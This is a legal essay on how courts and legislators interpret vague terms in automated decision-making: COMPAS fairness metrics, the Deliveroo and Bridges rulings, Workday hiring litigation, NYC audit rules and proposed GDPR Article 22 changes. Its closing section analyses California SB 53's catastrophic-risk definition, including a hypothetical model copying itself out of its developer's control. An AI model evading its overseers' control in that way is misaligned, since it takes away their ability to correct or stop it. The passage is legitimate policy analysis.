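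ProPublica's data contained a mistake that inflated the rate of reoffending. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the overall two-year rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, but finds little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. Unrecorded crime is a harder problem because no correction of this kind can show how much there is. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, that group's base rate will look too high, and a program perfectly calibrated to arrests can still overstate the group's risk.

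Whether unequal errors harm anyone depends on how people use the score. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants longer sentences than low-risk ones. If the sentences were three years and one year, then under ProPublica's error rates, black defendants who never reoffended would get an average of 0.44 years (about five months) more than white defendants who never reoffended. If a high rating instead led to help with housing and work, the same false positives would mean that more black defendants got help they might not have needed. She concluded that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

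The Wisconsin Supreme Court didn't choose between the measures when it required written warnings about COMPAS in *Loomis*.

### What "fairly" adds in the GDPR

The GDPR doesn't specify a measure of fairness or an acceptable gap between groups. Recital 71 tells controllers to use appropriate statistical procedures when profiling people and to prevent discriminatory effects. In guidelines adopted in 2020, the European Data Protection Board said that fair processing must not be unjustifiably harmful, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading. A lender could meet every condition except the one on discrimination without counting how many reliable borrowers it refuses, and the discrimination condition mostly refers back to discrimination law.

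Regulators have applied fairness more confidently to manipulative design. In 2023, the Board instructed the Irish data protection authority to add a breach of fairness to its decision against TikTok, because two pop-ups nudged teenagers towards making their accounts or videos public. The decision gives designers specific guidance to present the private and public options neutrally. But fairness didn't decide the case alone, as Ireland fined TikTok €345 million for several breaches, including settings that made children's accounts public by default.

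The year before, the Board had also told Ireland's regulator to add a finding of unfairness to its decisions against Facebook and Instagram. There too, the companies had broken more specific rules, on transparency and on the legal basis for advertising. CK and OQ likewise won under the articles on access and automated decisions. A lawyer who can rely on a specific rule has little reason to stake a case on a word as vague as "fairness", so courts have had few occasions to say what fairness requires by itself.

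### Comparison, justification and alternatives

Judges and regulators apply fairness mostly through discrimination law. Both American and European law distinguish between using a protected characteristic openly and using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group. Americans call the second disparate impact, and Europeans call it indirect discrimination. *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a Dutch summary of fairness methods, gives sex as an example of the first. An algorithm with a variable for sex discriminates directly, and the law forbids it unless a statutory exception applies.

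In an American disparate-impact case about hiring, the court first compares how a practice affects different groups. If one group does substantially worse, the employer must show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less harmful practice that would have served it as well. European courts cover the last two steps by asking whether the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

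In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a guideline that comes close to a numerical target. They would generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an employer hires 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below the threshold. If the employer had hired 32 women, it would have met the guideline exactly.

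The ratio is easy to calculate, but it depends on whether someone compares hires or rejections. The employer rejected 60 men and 72 women, and 60 divided by 72 is 0.83, so the same decisions look better when someone compares rejections. The ratio also doesn't show whether chance could explain the gap. If men and women were equally likely to succeed, a gap of at least 12 percentage points would still appear about 7% of the time, which is above the 5% limit that statisticians commonly use. A much larger employer that hired 4,000 of 10,000 men and 3,300 of 10,000 women would have a ratio of 0.825, but chance could hardly explain its gap.

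The agencies could act on a smaller difference if it was significant both statistically and in practice, and disregard a larger one based on small numbers. An employer can therefore use the guideline to judge when to expect questions, but not whether it has broken the law. The employer also can't fix the ratio by giving one group a lower pass mark, because American employment law has prohibited that for race and sex since 1991.

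### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

On 31 December 2020 the Tribunale di Bologna found indirect discrimination without calculating any rate. Three trade unions had challenged how the food delivery company Deliveroo let riders book shifts. Every Monday, the 15% of riders with the best statistics could book from 11:00, the next 25% from 15:00 and everyone else from 17:00. The statistics measured how reliably riders turned up for booked shifts and how often they worked at the busiest times, Friday to Sunday evenings. One rider testified that he could book up to 40 hours in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the third.

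A rider who booked a shift had to log in within 15 minutes of its start or his reliability score would fall. The system recorded the same absence whether he had overslept, fallen ill, stayed with a sick child or joined a strike. The judge found this "blindness" discriminatory because the company treated different situations alike and so disadvantaged strikers, whose union activity Italian law protects as a personal conviction.

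Deliveroo replied that a striking rider could log in and refuse every order, or cancel a day ahead. But the app checked his location, so he would have had to travel to his delivery zone to refuse orders. If he cancelled a day ahead, Deliveroo could have replaced him and the strike would have had no effect. The judge rejected both suggestions as incompatible with a right to strike.

The unions didn't have to show how many strikers had dropped into a lower group. Under Italian law, they only needed to produce facts, which could include statistics, from which a judge could presume discrimination. Deliveroo then had to disprove discrimination, but it never explained exactly how it calculated the scores. Purificato stresses in *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo’s Algorithm* that the court found the system potentially discriminatory. Judging a system by its potential effect is reasonable when that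 effect is obvious from its design, as it was here, because absences lowered the score and strikers are absent. This approach would not work for a model with 300 inputs, whose effect on strikers nobody could predict without data.

Deliveroo also failed to justify the practice. It argued mainly that self-employed riders didn't need to give reasons for missing work, which the judge considered an abstract claim without evidence. The company already used a less harmful alternative, as staff could restore a rider's statistics if the platform crashed or he had an accident that affected consecutive shifts. The judge inferred that Deliveroo had deliberately chosen not to do the same for strikes and illness.

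In 2020, the Court of Bologna condemned Deliveroo's booking system, which the company had abandoned that November, and ordered Deliveroo to publish the ruling and pay the unions €50,000. The headline of Fondazione Marco Biagi's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020) calls "Frank" a discriminatory algorithm, but according to Deliveroo, Frank assigned orders and had nothing to do with bookings. Other platforms could take a clear lesson from the case, which is to let riders give a reason for an absence and not to penalise reasons that the law protects.

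The ruling also suggests that a program can discriminate even without data on a protected characteristic, contrary to a common belief about fair software. Deliveroo's system discriminated because it didn't account for why riders were absent. To treat people fairly, a company may have to collect sensitive information, such as a sick note, and then protect it under the GDPR.

### The duty to test facial recognition

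South Wales Police used cameras and software called NeoFace Watch to compare faces in public places with a list of wanted people. Edward Bridges, whose face the cameras had probably scanned twice, challenged the practice. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled for him on several grounds, including that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. The court also found that the police had breached the duty of British public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, because they had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities.

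In R (Bridges) v South Wales Police, Bridges did not allege that the police's facial recognition software was biased, and the lower court had found no firm evidence that it was. The Court of Appeal thought that relying on this lack of evidence "put the cart before the horse", because the public sector equality duty exists to make authorities look for problems they might otherwise miss. The duty concerns process, so the police could breach it even if the software turned out to be unbiased.

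A police officer had tried to show that it was. He reviewed 290 alerts from 2017 and 2018, of which 82 were correct and 208 were false.

| | Alerts | Correct | False | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |

Many of the false alerts for women involved two people on the list with unusually generic faces. People he classed as white north European accounted for 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false alerts. He concluded that he had seen no bias.

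The judges answered that he didn't know how many people of each sex or ethnic group had walked past without causing an alert. He had calculated how often an alert was wrong (*1 − PPV*), but the case also required something like the false positive rate, though the judges didn't use these terms. If the cameras scanned 100,000 men and 50,000 women, the software raised false alerts for about 0.12% of men and 0.17% of women. If they scanned 50,000 men and 100,000 women instead, the figures would be about 0.25% and 0.08%, and men would fare worse.

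The police couldn't supply the missing numbers because, to protect privacy, they deleted the data of people who caused no alert. The judges accepted this but still expected some other test, either by the force itself or through independent verification. A force could, for example, have volunteers of known sex and ethnicity walk past the cameras.

The software's maker said that it had trained the program on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but it kept the details confidential. The court understood the secrecy but found that it didn't excuse the police, because an authority can't delegate this duty to a supplier. Two people, at least one a police officer, had to agree before anyone acted on an alert. The court found this insufficient because people also misidentify strangers, and their involvement didn't show whether the software was biased.

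The duty to inquire works well as a test of whether an authority has done anything. An outsider can ask for the bias test, and if there isn't one, the authority will probably lose. The outcome is much harder to predict once a test exists, because the court spoke of "unacceptable bias" without saying which error rate to compare or how large a gap it would accept. A police force that found false alerts for 0.10% of white passers-by and 0.13% of black passers-by would know that it had complied with the duty, but not whether it could keep using the cameras.

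### Rejected applicants and missing ages

Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening tools from Workday, a software company. He received no offers, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). In July 2024 a federal court in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims proceed. The court accepted that Workday might be liable as an agent of the employers that used its tools, even though Workday was not the one hiring.

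In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age discrimination claim against Workday. Workday argued that employers had used its tools in different ways. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, she replied that differences between units do not defeat a claim if statistics can prove the net impact of a unified policy.

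The word "net" matters because combining employers' results can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose one employer selects 50 of 100 younger applicants and 30 of 100 older ones, and another selects 40 of 100 younger applicants and 50 of 100 older ones. At the first employer, the selection rate for older applicants is 0.60 times the rate for younger ones. Together the employers select 90 of 200 younger applicants and 80 of 200 older ones, which raises the ratio to 0.89. The older applicants might have a good case against the first employer and a poor one against a company that supplied software to both.

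Workday then challenged the age claim, arguing in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, according to HR Dive. Two federal appeals courts had agreed with that reading, but Judge Lin did not. In June she also refused to dismiss claims under California law, and in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the ruling on the age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates.

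More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to split them up again, and to refuse permission for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out Workday's arguments. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the great majority of those who joined, that two different companies built the three features in dispute, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. It adds that the applicants' own expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged contains no ages. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

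The argument about missing ages could be the most damaging. Without ages, nobody can calculate a selection rate for applicants over 40, let alone an error rate, so a court would have no measures to choose between. Experts can sometimes estimate age from graduation dates or work history, but the parties can dispute those estimates too. In *Bridges*, missing data counted against the police because they had a duty to find out. A private company has no such duty under disparate-impact law, and the applicants bear the initial burden of proof.

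Workday also argues that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it looks because people join a lawsuit like this after employers reject them. If the software cut older applicants' chances of getting a job from 10% to 5%, most would still report rejection from both kinds of employer. A useful comparison would need the results of everyone who applied, including those who got the job.

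### The Dutch approach to proof

In the Netherlands, applicants can take such a complaint to the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the national human rights institute, without going to court. According to Law & More's *Discrimination in recruitment*, an applicant has to put forward facts that suggest discrimination. The employer must then prove that the protected characteristic played no part in its decision, which is hard for a company that uses a model it can't explain. The institute's *Recruiter of computer?* tells employers that they are responsible for discrimination by an algorithm even when it is accidental.

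In February 2025 the institute ruled that Meta had discriminated by sex in how Facebook showed job advertisements to Dutch users. Researchers had placed test advertisements and found that the algorithm showed some jobs mainly to women and others mainly to men. This raised a presumption of discrimination, which Meta did not rebut. The comparison was close to selection-rate parity, and it suits advertising because people can't apply for vacancies they never see. However, the institute's rulings don't bind the parties, and it didn't specify how equal the audiences must be. A 97% female audience would plainly be a problem, but a 58% female audience might only reflect who was online that day.

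### American governments step back

US federal regulators used to help define disparate impact, but they have largely stopped. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using the theory to enforce civil rights laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on assessing the impact of hiring software. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it from its lending rules in 2026.

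The order didn't change the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991, so job applicants can still sue over it, as the *Mobley* litigation shows. But an agency can demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit, and it can publish a threshold that applies to every company. A private claimant has to seek each data set in court, and the ruling may depend on one company's software.

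Colorado had planned to go further than federal law. Its 2024 act would have required companies that built or used high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the systems' impact. The legislature postponed these duties from February to June 2026 (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, before they took effect. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

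Colorado's AI law now mainly imposes duties to tell people about automated decisions, keep records and provide for human review. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies had complained that the original act would stifle innovation. Critics of the change wanted to keep the old duties, and EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* describes the deleted provisions as important safety and testing requirements.

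"Reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination was a standard, so courts would have had to work out which tests a careful company runs and how large a gap between groups it tolerates. They will now never decide those questions under this act. The new duties are easier to check, since a company either sent a notice or didn't. But a lender could send every notice on time and keep thorough records while using a model that wrongly refuses applicants from one group four times as often as those from another. Those records might help someone bring a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

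### Whether the law should choose a measure

The best reason for legislatures not to specify a single fairness measure is that different mistakes matter in different settings. Chouldechova thought equal selection rates could suit jobs and university places but were hard to defend for predicting crime, where they could mean detaining people just to make the rates equal. False positives matter most when a high score keeps someone in jail, while false negatives matter most when a high score brings help, because the people the program misses go without. If a legislature had required equal selection rates for all software in 2016, judges would have had to apply that rule to bail decisions as well as job advertisements.

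An open standard also lets a judge respond to a problem that no group measure would reveal. For example, the Bologna court did not need a statistic to conclude that a striker should not have to cycle to work to prove that he was on strike.

Without a measure, though, it can be impossible for a designer to know when the work is finished. TU/e's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a Dutch research report, describes the classical approach as treating fairness as an optimisation problem, and an engineer can't optimise until somebody chooses what to measure. The lender with Groups A and B approves 50% of one group and 80% of the other, a ratio of 0.625. Its software has predictive parity but would fall far short of the four-fifths guideline if that guideline covered loans. The lender could argue that the gap results from accurate predictions, and a court might well accept that avoiding bad loans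 is a legitimate aim.

Suppose an engineer finds another model that approves 58% of Group A, raising the ratio to 0.725. It wrongly refuses 50 fewer reliable borrowers but approves 30 more who default. This may be the less harmful alternative the law refers to, depending on whether it serves the lender as well as the first model. Neither American nor European law specifies how many bad loans a lender must accept to narrow a gap, so the engineer can't determine which model to install from these measures alone.

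Some of this uncertainty is avoidable. A regulator could require companies in one field to report one measure and justify any result that crosses a set threshold, as under the four-fifths guideline for hiring. Companies would know what to measure and when to justify it, and judges could still consider context when deciding whether the justification was good enough. But companies would also need to record the relevant characteristics, and the police in *Bridges* and the parties in *Mobley* had no such records.

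## What happens after a term has been interpreted

A ruling on a vague term has little effect until somebody acts on it. The company that lost may comply, adopt procedures that merely look like compliance, or rearrange its business so that the law no longer covers it. A legislature that dislikes the courts' reading can rewrite the provision.

### Making a company obey

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber in a case brought by Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps platform workers obtain their data. The case concerned two dismissed drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. Uber did not give the drivers everything the judges had ordered, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for every further day of delay, according to Eurofound.

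At €4,000 a day, €584,000 corresponds to 146 days of delay. The sum is small for Uber, roughly seven minutes of its 2025 turnover. A year of delay would cost €1.46 million, and a company that valued the secrecy of its fraud rules more than that could keep paying. The 2026 fine was about 1,400 times as large, but a daily penalty is tied more closely to what the drivers wanted, because it grows until the company hands over the information, while a fine punishes past conduct.

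Daily penalties work best when the order is precise, because someone has to decide on which day the company complied. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining automated decision-making* that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that complied with the ruling. The deadline is easy to check, but deciding whether the agency's letter is good enough may take another hearing, as CK discovered when the City of Vienna refused to enforce her order.

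Few rejected job applicants can afford to pursue a company this far, so enforcement depends largely on regulators. The European Data Protection Board has chosen automated recruitment for its coordinated enforcement action in 2027. Each year, participating national authorities examine the same subject, some by questionnaire and some by formal investigation, and then pool their findings. Earlier rounds covered the right of access and the right to erasure.

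Recruitment is a good sector for an authority to investigate because many employers believe that their recruiters make the decisions, and the authority can demand records that applicants never see. It could ask each employer how many applications the software rejected before anyone opened them, and how often recruiters departed from the software's ranking of the rest. These figures would be more informative than simply asking employers whether their human involvement was meaningful, since most would say yes.

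### When procedures replace results

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but did not specify what an employer had to do. Employers wrote equal opportunity policies, appointed equal opportunity officers and set up grievance procedures. These measures showed good intentions whether or not they changed who got hired. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended them to one another until most large employers had them. Judges then began to treat them as a sign that an employer was obeying the law. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the organisations that a law regulates end up supplying its meaning.

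In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues tested the theory on 1,024 federal court opinions about employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished between merely mentioning an employer's procedures, treating them as relevant evidence, and deferring to them. Judges deferred when they inferred from a procedure's existence that the employer had not discriminated, without asking whether the procedure worked. Deference became more common over time. It was most likely when the employee had little power and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as a motive.

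Meaningful human involvement is hard to observe too. If Edelman's theory holds for Article 22, courts will gradually accept training certificates, written protocols and signed logs as proof of meaningful involvement, and companies will learn to produce them. This would be symbolic compliance, in which companies adopt procedures that appear to follow the law but don't change the decisions.

Ari Waldman, an American legal scholar, applied the theory to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). He argued that privacy statutes are full of vague terms, which companies define in practice through privacy officers, impact assessments, policies and audit trails. Compliance staff and software vendors do much of this work. The staff tend to treat it as a way to reduce the company's legal risk, while the vendors build their own reading of the law into their products. A regulator who accepts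 the paperwork may never look at what the company does with people's data.

European judges have mostly resisted this so far. The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's uncontested account of its fraud team in 2021, but the appeal judges examined it more closely two years later. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal refused to accept a two-person check of facial recognition alerts as a substitute for a test of bias. The terms of SCHUFA's contracts with its customers did not satisfy the Bayreuth court.

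These are only a handful of cases, though, and most came early. American courts took decades to become deferential, and by then nearly every large employer had the same procedures. Legislators can reach the same result much faster, as California did when it defined human involvement by things a business can easily document.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, imposes mostly procedural requirements. An employer may use an automated tool to choose between candidates only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool.

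The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, much as under the four-fifths guideline, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, unless someone brought a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion, a phrase about as vague as "draws strongly". In April 2023 the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection issued rules that narrowed the phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment.

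Suppose an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and work experience 25%, so the law covers the tool. If the employer swaps the first two weights, the tool falls outside the law, provided that nobody uses the score to overrule other conclusions. The change is quick to make, and in most cases the same candidate will still get the job.

The weighting rule is easy for a designer to apply, and two judges with the same spreadsheet would reach the same result. But only the employer has the spreadsheet, and many recruiters don't use explicit weights. Without them, the employer can decide for itself how important the score was.

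For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 published audits, under 5% of the sample, and 13 notices to candidates. The missing audits don't prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer might use no automated tool, use one that the rules exclude, or ignore its duties. A job applicant looking at its website can't tell which, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

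In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report on the city's enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline did not reach the department. Applicants were also unlikely to complain in large numbers, because someone who never receives a notice may not know that software scored them.

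New York supports Edelman's theory less than it first appears to. She described organisations that adopt visible procedures because a law is vague and they want to look legitimate, but most employers in the study published no procedure at all. The rules had made a vague phrase more precise, and the narrow definition gave employers a way to stay outside the law or conclude that it did not apply to them. Penalties of no more than $500 for a first violation gave them little reason to be cautious.

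The theory's last stage has not yet been tested there. In that stage, an employer accused of discrimination would show a court its published audit, and the judge would accept it as proof of fairness without looking at how the employer used the tool.

### Practices that companies did change

Some procedures do change how organisations behave. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly followed 708 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Diversity training and bias-conscious evaluations of managers did little to increase the share of women and black people in management. Affirmative action plans, committees and staff responsible for diversity, which made particular people answerable for progress, increased it much more. A delivery platform might therefore achieve more by making one manager responsible for the share of planted errors that its reviewers catch than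 by sending every reviewer on a yearly course.

Vague law can also make companies more careful. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed leading American privacy officers for *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). The officers said that uncertainty about what regulators might punish next had led them to go beyond formal compliance and ask what customers expected. Waldman replied in *Designing Without Privacy* (2018). He interviewed engineers and other staff who built products, and found that the officers' broad view of privacy had seldom reached them. Both findings can be true, because a privacy officer can sincerely hold a demanding view of the law that never affects the software, so a regulator would learn more by interviewing the engineers.

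Companies have also dropped disputed practices. Uber has ended its automated deactivations, SCHUFA has replaced its old score, and Deliveroo has abandoned its shift-booking system.

It is harder to show that the courts' interpretations caused these changes. SCHUFA introduced its new score more than two years after the Court of Justice ruled against it, but it was also facing lawsuits, bad publicity and possible new legislation. Deliveroo acted before the judgment. A company may change its system for commercial reasons or because it expects to lose in court. In the second case, the law has worked even though no ruling forced the change. The Uber case is the clearest of the three because a regulator identified particular conduct, which then stopped, although Uber disputes part of that account.

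### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a proposal that would amend Article 22. It would replace the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions with a list of cases in which a company may make them. It would also change the exception for contracts so that automation could be "necessary" for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise", for example by a person.

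The first change, from a prohibition with exceptions to a list of permitted cases, is smaller than it sounds. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026), from the EU's data protection authorities, notes that the list would be exhaustive, so both wordings permit the same decisions if they list the same cases. The wording matters in doubtful cases, because courts usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might read a list of permissions more generously.

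The Court of Justice held in SCHUFA that Article 22 is a prohibition. In their joint opinion, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor therefore wanted the new text to reflect that. They suggested wording under which a significant decision "shall not be based solely on automated processing" unless an exception applies, and asked for a recital confirming that people can still invoke the article as a right.

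European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected more strongly. It argued in *Beyond Simplification* that the change would turn a barrier against automated decisions into a framework for routinely justifying them.

The dispute over "necessary" matters more in practice. EDRi reads the present test as requiring automation to be indispensable to the contract, not just efficient or cheap. If that requirement were applied very strictly, the exception would hardly ever apply, because a person could in principle make almost any decision that software makes. The regulators accepted that this theoretical possibility shouldn't by itself rule out automation, and they understood the Commission to mean only that.

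The regulators disagreed with the Commission about which alternatives a company must consider. Under the Commission's Recital 38, a company with several equally effective automated systems should choose the least intrusive one. The regulators wanted automation to count as necessary only if no equally effective and less intrusive method existed, "automated or not".

Suppose an online lender receives 20,000 applications a day. If each took ten minutes to review, the lender would need about 417 people working eight-hour days. A landlord with one flat and six applicants could review them all in an hour. Under the Commission's wording, both could argue that automation is necessary as long as they chose the least intrusive software. Under the regulators' wording, the lender would still have a good argument, but the landlord probably wouldn't, because reading six applications would work just as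 well and might require less data.

The regulators' version doesn't define "equally effective", so a medium-sized lender with 200 applications a day would still be unsure. About four employees could handle the applications, but a court would have to decide whether their cost and slower answers made them less effective.

EDRi's best argument is that companies can create the need for automation through the way they design their services. A lender that advertises a decision within two minutes can say that no employee could meet that promise and that the contract therefore requires automation. A court could avoid this result by asking what the borrower needs from the contract, which is the loan, rather than what the advertisement promised. The Commission's draft would still allow that approach, but its wording would give the lender more support for its argument.

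EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, a news release on the joint opinion, lists these changes among those that need "fine-tuning", but urges legislators to reject the Commission's new definition of personal data altogether. The wider contract exception would affect which solely automated decisions are lawful, but not which decisions count as solely automated. A borrower refused by the lender's software could still ask for human intervention and an explanation. EDRi fears that the intervention would become a formality if the software made thousands of such decisions a day.

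### What is left of the change

In March 2026, reports suggested that the member states had dropped the Article 22 changes. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council's first compromise text appeared to have dropped changes to the article's "architecture". EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* described the whole proposal to weaken the article as "no longer present".

Part of it survived in later Council documents. In a note dated 17 April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the country chairing the negotiations explained that its compromise preserved Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The clarification about contracts had moved to Recital 38. The Council's 21 May version still included the clarification, under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to take it.

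| | Commission, November 2025 | Regulators, February 2026 | Council drafts, April and May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of Article 22(1) | A list of permitted cases | A prohibition with exceptions | A prohibition with exceptions |
| A human could also decide | Does not prevent automation; stated in the article and the recital | Does not by itself prevent automation; stated only in the recital | Does not prevent automation; stated in the recital |
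| Alternatives to compare | Other automated systems | Any equally effective method, automated or not | The regulators' comparison with non-automated methods does not appear |

The member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's final position on 21 October, two weeks after failing to adopt an earlier compromise. The late changes that Rijo (2026) describes in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* concerned trade secrets and the burden on small companies, not automated decisions. If the October text keeps the arrangement from May, the Council has rejected the Commission's rewriting of the prohibition but kept a weaker form of the Commission's main point about contracts.

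Even a recital can influence the outcome of a case, as Recital 71 did in SCHUFA. Judges deciding whether the landlord's software was necessary would find no answer in the article, but they would find a recital which states that a human alternative is no obstacle. They could still rule against the landlord under the GDPR's separate principle of data minimisation, which limits a company to the data it needs. The regulators pointed out that this principle already requires companies to choose the least intrusive of equally effective options.

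None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and negotiations can't start until the European Parliament settles its own, which it expects to do in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. In June, a joint draft report from its civil liberties and industry committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier committee text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Ireland was due to lead the talks for the Council, but its presidency ends in December, so Lithuania will probably take over.

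### Germany's new scoring provision

Germany has already changed its law. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, in force since 20 November 2026, deals with the legal ground for scoring, which the Bayreuth court could not find in the old Section 31.

The government first proposed a section 37a in February 2024, two months after the ruling, in a bill that lapsed when the parliamentary term ended early. The bill took a different approach from the court, listing what a score could not contain rather than defining how strongly a lender must rely on it. It would have barred agencies from using a person's name, address data, social media data, payments into and out of a bank account, or sensitive data such as health records. It would also have barred them from scoring children.

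The bill would also have entitled people to learn which criteria influenced their score most, the relative weight of those criteria and how informative the score was. The Dresden court ordered SCHUFA to disclose similar information in 2025, but the Federal Court of Justice later set that order aside. Legislation can grant such a right directly, without a court having to derive it from the words "meaningful information".

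A list of forbidden data is much easier to apply than the phrase "draws strongly". An engineer can delete the address field before building the model, and a regulator can check that it has gone. But it can still be unclear whether the list covers a particular piece of data. In the invented example, Eva's scorecard gave her 4 points out of 20 because she had lived at her address for only a year. It never used the street or the district, so the agency could argue that the length of her stay was not address data. Eva could reply that the agency had worked it out from her old and new addresses.

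New EU rules on consumer credit began to apply on the same day as section 37a. Under Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, a borrower can ask for human intervention and a clear explanation whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing. The assessment does not have to be "solely" automated. A lender whose staff carefully review every score may stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but that review no longer exempts it from explaining the assessment to a consumer who asks.

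## Drafting alignment goals as legal duties

Some legislators now want the law to secure alignment goals, which are properties that people want an AI system's behaviour to have, such as staying under human control or causing no catastrophe. Words like "control" and "acceptable risk" are at least as vague as "solely" and "meaningful", and misinterpreting them could do far more harm than wrongly refusing someone a loan.

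### The wording of current texts

California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

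Under the act's definition of catastrophic risk, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

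The act's threshold of 50 victims is a rule that anyone could apply after a disaster by counting. But a developer has to assess catastrophic risk beforehand, by judging whether there is a "foreseeable and material risk" that its model will "materially contribute" to harm on that scale. The definition works as a standard for that judgment. Suppose one engineer thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model will help someone kill 60 people, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000. The threshold can't settle their disagreement, because the act doesn't specify how likely a risk must be to count as material.

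The threshold also misses harm spread across separate incidents. If a model helped with ten attacks that each killed 40 people, 400 people would die without any single incident reaching the threshold. The word "control", by contrast, might cover too much. If a model copies itself from the developer's servers to a user's because the user told it to, it has evaded the developer's control while remaining under the user's. The act refers to the control of the "developer or user" but doesn't specify what happens when the two conflict.

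New York's RAISE Act has moved towards the Californian text. As first proposed, it covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening is foreseeable, and arguably a material risk, but it is not probable. The threshold for "critical harm" was 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An earlier version of SB 53 also used 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The number is a political choice, and it can determine whether a law applies, since an incident with 70 victims would not meet a threshold of 100.

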